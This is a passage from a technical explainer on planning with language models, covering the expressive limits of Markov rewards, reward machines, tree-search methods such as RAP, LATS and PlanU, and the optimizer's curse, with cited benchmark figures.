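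The two studies also differ in their models, prompts and number of examples, so they don't show which change made self-criticism work. Bohnet and colleagues got clear gains with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, but none on Blocksworld with the smaller Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that the model's ability matters. All these models are now old. Their most common remaining error was to accept a wrong plan. This does more damage than rejecting a correct one, because acceptance ends the loop, while rejection leaves another chance.

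In Blocksworld, VAL performs the same check exactly and takes almost no compute. Bohnet and colleagues see more practical use for language models in tasks such as planning a holiday or scheduling meetings, which are harder to give to a classical planner. But their critique worked best when the prompt listed every action's preconditions, and a request to plan a holiday doesn't include such a list.

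## Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Even a perfect evaluator needs a well-defined goal, and people usually state goals in ordinary language. "Put A on B and B on C" translates directly into a goal test. Instructions such as "do X before Y", "never spend more than 20 in total" and "leave everything as you found it" are harder to translate, because the current state and action may not show whether the agent has obeyed.

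In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number that the agent receives over time (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*).

### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, since results may depend on chance. They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can reproduce the ranking exactly when five conditions hold:

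- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as a certain banana.
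- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

Completeness requires that a person either prefer one of any two outcomes or find them equally good. But a person may be unable to compare values such as justice and mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals that involve such incomparable values.

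The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice and guarantee a numerical value for every complete history. A designer could then define the reward as the change in this value at each step, but calculating it might require the entire history. The fifth condition removes that need by ensuring that an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse which one is preferred. "Do X before Y" violates this condition, because doing Y next is good if the agent has done X and bad otherwise. Adding facts to the state can repair a failure of the fifth condition, but not of the other four.

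### A task with no reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

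In one example, an agent passes through two states, goes left or right in each, and must choose a different action in the second state than in the first. "Left, right" must score higher than "left, left", so going right in the second state must earn more than going left. But "right, left" must also score higher than "right, right", so going left there must earn more than going right. No reward based only on these states and actions can meet both requirements. If the second state also records the agent's first choice, the designer can reward the opposite action there.

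Whether a step-by-step reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action. But the designer must already know the solution, and the reward may rank imperfect plans badly, which matters when a planner can't find the best one.

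Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or reports that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no reward that could express them, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

### What each instruction adds to the state

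Suppose the hand must lift B before C while building the tower. The shortest plan takes eight actions: pick up B, put it back, then carry out the usual six. The blocks are in the starting arrangement twice during this plan, and the hand must pick up B the first time and unstack C the second time. If the state records only the arrangement, any reward that makes unstacking C the best choice the second time also makes it the best choice the first time.

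The state must therefore also record which of the two blocks the hand lifted first. This gives 45 states instead of 22: the start, where the hand has lifted neither block, and 22 arrangements for each possible first block. The reward is 1 for completing the tower if the hand lifted B first, and 0 otherwise. Some orderings don't need to be recorded because the rules already enforce them. For example, the hand must take C off A before it can lift A.

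A spending limit requires the state to include how much of the budget remains. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) assigns costs to the four block actions: 1 for picking up or putting down, 2 for unstacking and 3 for stacking. The six-action plan costs 11. If the hand returns to the starting arrangement with 11 of its 20 units left, it can still finish, and the state is worth 0.59. With 10 left, it cannot finish, and the same arrangement is worth 0. Combining the 22 arrangements with the 21 possible remaining amounts gives at most 462 states, plus one for having overspent.

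Zhang and Liu's planner, CATS, adds the remaining budget to the tree search used in RAP. It subtracts each action's cost from the budget, keeps separate action values for each remaining budget, and stops extending a path once the budget falls below zero. The reward for reaching the goal is 100 minus the amount spent. The table shows success rates on problems whose shortest solution has six actions.

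| Budget | GPT-4.1 alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone | CATS with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the cheapest plan | 2% | 2% | 71% |
| The cheapest plan plus a margin | 18% | 38% | 72% |
| No limit | 40% | 84% | 76% |

DeepSeek-R1 could solve most of these problems, but rarely within the tightest budget. On problems that needed twelve actions, it succeeded within that budget only 6% of the time. The comparison used models that are now old, and it doesn't show how much the budget record itself helped, because CATS also had a search algorithm and an exact simulator.

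The goal "Leave everything as you found it" requires a record of how things were at the start. For the blocks, the state would contain both the current arrangement and the original one, and the reward would compare them when the agent finishes. With 13 possible starting arrangements in which the hand is empty, there are 286 combinations of current and original arrangements.

The user may instead mean that the agent must always be able to put things back, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call this a modal task, because it concerns what the agent can do, not only what it does. Suppose A and B contain magnets that lock together when they touch. Stacking A on B still produces the same arrangement, but the hand can no longer undo it, so the reward has to penalise an action that was harmless without the magnets.

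Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but that generally no single reward can express it in all of them. They object that writing a new reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, in which an agent normally starts without a model of its surroundings. This objection matters less for a planner, which can use its world model to check whether a way back exists, although errors in that model then cause errors in the reward.

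### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives a systematic way to add the missing facts. A reward machine divides a task into a finite set of stages, U. One rule determines the next stage when certain events happen, and another determines the reward. A separate labelling function detects the events. The table shows a reward machine for building the tower with B lifted before C.

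| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lifted | The hand lifts B | B came first | 0 |
| Neither lifted | The hand lifts C | Failed, task ends | 0 |
| B came first | The tower is complete | Done, task ends | 1 |

The reward isn't Markov if the state is only the arrangement of blocks. Adding the machine's current stage to the state makes the reward Markov, so the Bellman equation applies again.

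The stages can also speed up learning. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations. If it reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the learning algorithm can treat that step as if the robot had been carrying coffee, and so learn the way to the office in advance.

A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can track a budget of 20 whole units but not a count that may grow without limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory with no fixed size.

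Language models can now write reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, by Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o wrote both the machine and the code that detects its events, and a second model criticised the drafts. In a Minecraft-like game, an agent trained with one of these machines learned to gather the materials for mining a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

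*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tested instructions such as "never pick up a box" and "always pick up red objects before blue objects". In 114 of 120 runs, the model's machine was equivalent to one written by experts, and the other six were malformed. Recognising events was harder. A simulated robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. Using the same expert-written machine, it succeeded 53% of the time when a vision model detected the events in images and 97% of the time with correct event labels.

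### What more state cannot fix

A step-by-step reward can express some kinds of caution about risk if the state is enlarged. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that replacing one Markov reward with another can't generally produce this kind of caution. But a designer can add the total so far to the state, as with the football coach's score, and give the square root of the final total as the only reward. The guaranteed option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

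Other goals concern the whole policy. Suppose a user scores a policy by its average result minus four times the variance, which measures how much results differ between runs. A policy that always gets 0 scores 0, and one that always gets 1 scores 1. Flipping a coin to choose between them gives an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, worse than either. Under any reward, the expected return of the coin flip lies between those of the two policies, so no reward can produce this ranking, even if the state contains the full history.

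A limit on average spending causes a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the limit is 20. One policy costs 20 and succeeds 60% of the time, and another costs 30 and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheaper policy is better because the other exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent follows its policy or does nothing at no cost. The expensive policy then costs 15 on average and succeeds 45% of the time, while the cheaper one succeeds 30% of the time, so the preference reverses. A rule against ever spending more than 20 avoids this problem because it applies to each run separately.

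Special algorithms exist for many of these goals, but they don't simply maximise one expected sum. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and found none that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise.

A formal method can't settle what an unclear instruction means. Zhang and Liu give "comfortable travel budget" as an example of a limit without a number. If a user asks for a tower and adds "leave everything as you found it", the second instruction can't literally apply to everything, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. A language model can choose an interpretation and write a precise reward machine for it, but the machine may still reward the wrong thing.

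### Plans that fail later

Often a reward could have expressed the goal, but the designer left part of it out. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies the consequences in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 kinds of object. Its program checks whether each action in a plan is possible and tracks hidden effects such as contamination. An immediate failure blocks an action, as when the agent tries to chop without holding a knife. A latent failure lets the plan continue but spoils the result or creates a hazard, as when the agent slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Lu and colleagues also classify this second example as irreversible, because no later action can make the salad safe.

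In a test of six language models on 100 cooking tasks, 29% to 56% of each model's plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one. Most plans also had immediate failures, so many of them would have stopped before the latent failure mattered. The results for different ways of using GPT-5.4 are more informative.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
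|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Choose each action after seeing the last result (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Predict state changes before each action | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check each action for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Predict changes and check for hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 |

With ReAct, nearly every action was possible, but latent failures increased. The model could correct blocked actions because the simulator reported them, but the simulator did not report contamination. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions taken to correct mistakes also created more opportunities for latent failures.

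A Markov reward can express the kitchen's safety requirements, although it cannot express a penalty on variance. The simulator's state records whether the board is contaminated, so a designer can penalise serving food that has touched it. If the agent's own state doesn't include this fact, the agent also lacks information that the reward depends on.

A designer can distinguish an incomplete reward from an impossible one by comparing two runs that the user would judge differently. If the runs differ in a state or action that the reward can already use, the designer can correct the reward. If they differ only in something that happened earlier, such as the order in which the hand lifted B and C, the designer has to add that information to the state. If the user's judgement depends on how results vary across many runs, no reward for individual runs will reproduce it.

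Lu and colleagues also found plans that served the dish but left the stove on. A goal test that ends the task when the dish is served gives the agent no reason to turn the stove off afterwards. Adding "the stove is off" to the test fixes this, but the designer has to think of it. In the table, predicting state changes did not reduce latent failures unless the prompt also told the model to look for hazards.

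## How search uses the four parts

Tree search uses all four parts of an MDP. Each node is a state, and each edge is an action. The transition function gives the state that each edge leads to, and the rewards determine which branches the program explores further. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) follows one possible future in each iteration and records its return.

### One iteration on the blocks problem

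Suppose a program has completed three iterations from the start of the blocks problem, where C is on A and B stands beside them. Two iterations began by picking up B. One of these reached the goal after eight actions, for a return of 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The other hit the step limit and returned 0, so the average is 0.24. The remaining iteration began by unstacking C and also returned 0. The fourth iteration then goes through these phases:

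1. Selection: The program moves down the tree from the root. It favours actions with a high average return, but adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Picking up B scores 0.98 and unstacking C scores 1.05, so it unstacks C. It has now reached a state whose actions are not yet in the tree. This phase is simple arithmetic and needs no call to the language model.
2. Expansion: With C in the hand, the rules allow three actions: put C down, stack it on A or stack it on B. A program can list these, but in an open-ended task it would ask the language model to propose some candidates. The language model then predicts the state after each action, and another query scores the action.
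3. Simulation: The program takes the highest-scoring action and repeats the process from the new state, with the same kinds of calls at every step. Here it puts C down and happens to complete the shortest plan.
4. Backpropagation: The program updates the average return of every action along the path. The reward arrives with the sixth action, so from the start it is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The average for unstacking C rises from 0 to 0.30. This phase needs no call either.

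The program considered 13 candidate actions on the way from the expanded state to the goal. Each needed one query to predict the resulting state and another to score the action, so this iteration on a three-block problem took 26 queries.

### Choosing which branch to try

The usual selection rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

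Q(s, a) is the average return so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen action a there. The exploration weight w sets the size of the bonus. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that the rule treats each node as a separate bandit problem, with the actions as its arms.

The table shows the rule applied with w = 1 to a node the search has visited 10 times. At this node, the hand holds B, and A and C are on the table.

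| Action | Average return | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack B on C | 0.6 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Stack B on A | 0.4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Put B down | 0.3 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.82 |

The search puts B down, even though this action has the lowest average, because a single visit is weak evidence. If the averages stayed the same, the next six visits would all go to the two actions with lower averages before the search returned to stacking B on C. With a weight below about 0.32, it would stack B on C straight away. The right weight depends on the scale of the returns. If the returns are in the hundreds, a weight of 1 hardly affects the choice.

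UCT gives an untried action an infinite bonus, so it tries every action at a node once before repeating any. This is expensive when each trial needs many model calls. Wei and colleagues describe systems that add a policy prior, the language model's own probability for each action. The best-known rule of this kind is PUCT, which DeepMind used in its game-playing program AlphaZero:

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

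With c = 1 and priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three actions in the table score 0.88, 0.61 and 0.46, so the search now chooses to stack B on C.

A prior saves effort when the language model's first guess is good. At the start of the blocks problem, the model might give "pick up B" a probability of 0.95 and "unstack C from A" only 0.05. If picking up B averages 0.48 and unstacking C starts with a value of 0, PUCT will not try unstacking C until the node has had about 130 visits, and many language-model searches stop long before that.

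### RAP, with one model in two roles

RAP, the 2023 system by Hao and colleagues whose reward signals were described earlier, used LLaMA-33B as both agent and world model. As the world model, the language model predicted which facts about the blocks would change, and an ordinary program applied those changes to the state. RAP used the immediate score of an untried action as a first estimate of its value.

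RAP was tested on 201 Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks. It was compared with chain of thought, in which a model writes the whole plan step by step without a search. The table shows success rates by the length of the shortest plan.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
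| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Across all problems, RAP with 20 iterations succeeded 64% of the time, a third more often than the much stronger GPT-4. Nearly all of this lead came from the shorter problems. On the six-action problems, the difference was two percentage points.

RAP also had help that chain of thought lacked. A program limited the search to legal actions in each state, and any plan whose predicted final state met the goal received a very large reward. With this help, even a random search would often solve short problems. If three blocks are on the table and the goal is A on B, two random legal actions succeed one time in nine. Twenty random attempts would include a correct plan about 90% of the time, and the goal test would identify it. On the six-action problem with C on A,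 the same approach would succeed only 9% of the time. RAP's perfect score on two-action problems is therefore weak evidence about the language model, but its results on longer problems are harder to explain without useful guidance from the model and the rewards.

The difference was smaller in mathematics, where RAP had no list of valid actions and no goal test. On GSM8K, RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6% of problems, while a majority vote over ten independent chains of thought solved 46.8%. Combining the answers from RAP's iterations raised its score to 51.6%.

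Part of RAP's success comes from its compact state. When RAP scores an action, its prompt presents the current arrangement as the start of a new problem, without the history, so choosing the last few actions is like solving an easy problem. But the worked examples in the prompt then have longer plans than the remaining task. In a second experiment, which used Llama-2 70B on 602 problems, Hao and colleagues therefore shortened the examples as the search went deeper. When the examples' plans were as long as the test problem's shortest plan, RAP solved 65% of the problems and chain of thought solved 8%. With examples of mixed lengths, they solved 51% and 5%. On twelve-action problems, mixed lengths reduced RAP's success rate from 32% to 9%, so knowing the plan's length in advance was a substantial hint.

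After the last iteration, RAP usually returns the path with the highest total reward. Hao and colleagues found that this often worked better than following the highest values down the tree or choosing the most visited leaf.

### What each method needs

Other search methods use the same parts but need different things from the task.

| Method | Resettable environment | World model | Score for unfinished work | Goal test |
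|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search over text | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tree of Thoughts | No | No | Yes | Optional |
| RAP | No | Yes | Yes | Used in Blocksworld |
| Best-first search on websites | Yes | No | Yes | No, a high score ends the search |
| LATS | Yes, outside pure text tasks | No | Yes | Yes, at the end of each attempt |

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each depth and discards the rest. The breadth-first version of *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a beam search with a language model as the evaluator. The depth-first version follows the most promising path and backs up when the evaluator's score falls too low. Sharon points out that some descriptions of Tree of Thoughts merge the evaluator with the goal test. In Game of 24, the evaluator judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and the goal test checks whether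 the finished equation does.

On 100 fairly hard Game of 24 problems, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with chain of thought, 45% with a beam of one and 74% with a beam of five. Sampling 100 chains of thought per problem and counting the problem as solved if any chain was correct gave 49%. About 60% of the chains failed at the first step, which a search can avoid by comparing several first steps.

Beam search can't return to a state it has discarded. If the evaluator counts satisfied goal conditions in the blocks problem, a beam of one keeps the state with B on C and C on A after two actions and drops the state with all three blocks on the table, which is better. MCTS would keep both and could return to the better one.

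Best-first search also keeps its alternatives, in a queue ordered by score. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used it for agents on realistic copies of websites. The program takes the highest-scoring page from the queue, evaluates it, tries up to five actions there and adds the resulting pages to the queue. It stops when a page scores above a threshold or after 20 evaluations, then goes to the best page it has found.

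GPT-4o, the evaluator, judged whether a page showed success, progress or failure. These scored 1, 0.5 and 0, and the program averaged 20 such judgements. On 200 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of five evaluations and 37.0% with a budget of 20 evaluations. With one judgement per page instead of 20, the success rate was 28.5%. Replacing the evaluator with the benchmark's own success check raised the rate to 43.5%, although that check gives no credit for partial progress. Koh and colleagues estimate that the search can use up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without it.

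### Going back to an earlier state

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, which uses MCTS but takes its next states from the environment instead of a world model. The program samples several actions, carries out each one and asks the language model to score the result. The score also depends on how often the model proposed the same action. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts.

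LATS must be able to return to earlier states because every iteration starts at the root. When an attempt ends, the environment is in that attempt's final state, but UCT may select an action in a different branch. If the state is only text, the program can paste the earlier text back into the prompt. On a website, it has to restore the page. Koh and colleagues do this by resetting the site and replaying every action that led to that page, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed.

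LATS with GPT-3.5 correctly answered 63% of 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A version of RAP that could also look things up reached 54%, Tree of Thoughts 39%, and the best of 250 independent attempts 42%. Every method received feedback on whether its answer was correct, which real users usually can't provide. A successful LATS search used about 173,000 tokens, compared with 177,000 for RAP and 210,000 for Tree of Thoughts.

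Zhou and colleagues also ran LATS on WebShop, a simulated shop, with up to 30 attempts per instruction. An attempt ends when the agent buys something. Resetting the benchmark cancels each purchase, but the same search in a real shop could place many unwanted orders. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it requires.

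*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method for websites where some actions can't be undone. It separates temporary state, such as the scroll position, from persistent state, such as a shop's database. An action that changes persistent state is destructive. The search postpones destructive actions in favor of safe ones. After a destructive action, it marks every earlier state as invalid and makes the current state the new root.

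To return to an earlier page, the program jumps to the nearest stable web address and replays only the remaining steps. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page has changed, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab alone.

The program has to recognise a destructive action before taking it. It treats most buttons as potentially destructive and links as safe, then checks the network traffic after each action for requests that usually change data. A link that logs the user out could pass both checks. The second check comes too late to prevent harm, but it stops the search from relying on states that no longer exist. With GPT-4o, the system completed 54.6% of tasks on the WebArena benchmark. It also filtered invalid actions and merged duplicates, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of handling destructive actions.

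### What UCT's guarantee assumes

*Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) summarises the guarantee that UCT's action values converge to Q∗ and that its probability of choosing a suboptimal action at the root falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of iterations.

The proof is harder than for an ordinary bandit, whose arms have fixed payoff probabilities. In a tree, an action's payoff depends on the choices the search makes further down, which change as the search learns. In the example, unstacking C first returned 0 because the search had not yet found the rest of the plan. According to *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012), the original proof requires the expected average return of every action to converge and averages far from their limit to be sufficiently unlikely. The proof covers finite horizons, but extends to discounted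 problems if the search cuts off the tree at a depth beyond which rewards hardly matter.

According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later researchers objected that the original proof relies on independence assumptions that don't hold in practice. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah (2019) proved the claimed property for a different bonus, which grows as a power of the number of visits instead of its logarithm. That result covers deterministic transitions, and Cömer and colleagues extended it to random ones in 2025.

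The difference matters because logarithms grow very slowly. Suppose one action averages 0.6 and another keeps failing because its only good continuation is deep in the tree. With w = 1, UCT gives the failing action about 16 of the first 1,300 visits but only 50 of the first 65 million. AlphaZero's rule has a bonus similar to Shah's.

Language-model versions usually drop several of the assumptions behind these results:

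- The tree must contain every action, but sampled candidates may omit the best one.
- Simulated states must follow the true transition function. With a language model as the world model, the search can at best find the plan that is best according to that model.
- The returns must come from the task's reward. If an evaluator supplies them, the search converges on whatever the evaluator scores highest.
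- The number of iterations must be able to grow without limit. Wei and colleagues list typical budgets of 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics and 20 to 50 for agents.

LATS adds a further complication because its reflections change how the model acts during the search. The average returns may still converge, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### When an action has several results

The trees so far have one state at the end of each edge. This fails if stacking A on B works only four times in five and A otherwise drops onto the table. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate node between the action and its results. The node for "stack A on B" has two children, one for the goal and one for the state with A back on the table. Over 100 visits, about 80 go to the first and 20 to the second, so the action's average return reflects both. The search can also plan what to do after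 a drop.

Deng and colleagues use a choice between two stocks to show what happens without these nodes. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. RAP queries its world model several times and keeps only the most frequent result, so it treats stock B as a certain profit of 1 and buys it, even though B earns only 0.6 on average. Returning the path with the highest reward can cause the same mistake, since one lucky rollout can make stock B look better.

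PlanU also changes how the search stores and uses returns. Each action node holds a set of quantiles, which describe the whole range of returns. For stock B, the lowest 40% of returns are 0 and the rest are 1. By default, the selection rule uses only the mean of the quantiles, so PlanU doesn't avoid risk unless the designer changes this setting. PlanU gives a larger exploration bonus to states that seem new. It checks this by converting the text of each state into numbers that are similar for similar meanings, so a new wording of a familiar state gets only a small bonus.

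In the Blocksworld test, every action had a 20% chance of doing nothing. The table shows success on 145 problems that need at least six actions. RAP-E is a version of RAP with a different form of MCTS that accounts for uncertainty.

| Language model | RAP | RAP-E | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 33.8% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 41.4% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.0% | 44.8% | 45.5% |

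PlanU clearly improves on RAP with all three models, but its lead over RAP-E almost disappears with the last one.

PlanU takes its simulated states from the real environment, so, like LATS, it needs a way to reset that environment. Random results also make it harder to return to an earlier state by replaying actions. If every action fails one time in five, replaying a path of five successful actions restores the intended state only about 33% of the time. A simulator that can save and load states avoids this problem.

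### What extra computation buys

A full rollout takes many model calls, and its result may depend mostly on how well the model happened to choose along the way. *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces the rollout with a single step. One language model fills three roles: a planner proposes an action, a simulator predicts the result and a critic scores the action. The program averages the critic's score with a simple validity score and immediately passes the average up the tree. Each iteration takes about three calls, so the budget of 50 iterations can take about 150.

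SPIRAL was tested on tasks that require a plan of several tool calls. In the main comparison, each method attempted only the tasks that a single chain of thought had failed, and the final accuracy also counted the tasks that chain of thought had solved. With Llama 4 Maverick on a set of everyday services, SPIRAL reached 83.6% and LATS 67.4%. Chain of thought alone had solved about 58%, so SPIRAL solved roughly 61% of the remaining tasks and LATS 22%. With the stronger Qwen 2.5 72B, they reached 99.7% and 96.5%, which left little room for search to help.

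SPIRAL made more calls and took longer than chain of thought, but it used fewer tokens than sampling three or five chains. Increasing ordinary MCTS from 15 to 50 iterations had little effect on its accuracy, which went from 79.8% to 80.2% with Llama 4 and from 87.6% to 86.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. A single chain of thought from Llama 3.3 scored 94.9% on the same tasks, so adding a search can lower a capable model's accuracy.

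The simulator was especially important on the second set of tasks, which uses machine-learning tools from Hugging Face. Without it, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 69.5% with Llama 3.3 and from 93.0% to 55.3% with Llama 4. On the everyday services, Llama 4 lost only about two points, which is within the variation between runs.

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that a larger search budget can reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, trained a value network to score partial answers, and ran an AlphaZero-style search over sentences. The table compares this search with ReSCALE, their modified version.

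| Task | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and traced the decline to PUCT. The search kept returning to a few actions and left the others almost unexplored, and larger budgets made this imbalance worse. The search then favoured the most visited action at the root, so an action that gained visits early could decide the answer even if a less explored action was better.

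ReSCALE uses sequential halving at the root. With eight candidate actions and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of eight simulations. Each action gets one simulation in the first round, and the program drops the weaker half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the best two then get four each. When ReSCALE picks the candidates, it adds random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the language model's log-probabilities so that less likely actions sometimes enter the first round.

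In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method scored 60.1%. Putting PUCT back at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. These drops support the diagnosis, since the language model and value network stayed the same.

The repair made larger budgets useful again, but the gains were small. On GSM8K, going from the middle budget to the largest more than doubled the number of tokens and added half a percentage point. Sequential halving also relies on the value network to rank the remaining actions, so it can't correct an answer that the network consistently scores too high.

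## Why searching harder can pick a worse plan

ReSCALE fixed a fault in how a search divided its visits, but a larger search can also pick a worse plan when the algorithm works as intended. The planner returns the plan with the highest score, which may be a good plan or one the evaluator overrated. The largest overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose every candidate plan succeeds half the time, so each has a true value of 0.5, and an evaluator scores the plans with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of 10 scores is then about 0.65, the highest of 100 about 0.75, and the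 highest of 1,000 about 0.82, but the true value of the chosen plan is still 0.5.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any set of plans, provided each score is right on average:

score(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ score(chosen) − value(best) ≥ score(best) − value(best)

The first step holds because no plan has a higher value than the best plan, and the second because no plan has a higher score than the chosen one. The last difference averages zero, so the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its value.

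Search trees make this worse because they contain so many options. With ten actions per step and three steps, a tree has 1,000 leaves. If each leaf is actually worth 0.5 and the program passes the highest score up the tree, the starting state appears to be worth 0.82. MCTS reduces the problem by averaging returns, but averaging doesn't help if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the estimate is too optimistic even if the decision was the best one available. The table shows how much the quality of the choice depends on the plans. In the second case, the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5. In the third, nine plans in ten are ordinary ones worth 0.5, as in the first case. The tenth is an unusual plan worth only 0.3, and its score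 has a standard deviation of 0.25. Larger errors are plausible for unusual plans because an evaluator trained on ordinary plans has had few examples of them.

| Candidates | Equal plans: score | Equal plans: real value | Varied plans: score | Varied plans: real value | Some unusual plans: score | Some unusual plans: real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
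| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

When the plans vary and the errors are all the same size, searching harder finds better plans, although only half the apparent gain is real. When some of the candidates are unusual, searching harder finds worse plans. An unusual plan has the highest score 9% of the time among 10 candidates and 83% among 1,000.

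A planner is less likely to be misled when its options differ widely in value. With three equal options, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their values are one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which raised the second excess from the original paper's 0.22 to 0.54. Errors that all plans share also do less harm, because an evaluator that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

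### When correct plans are rare

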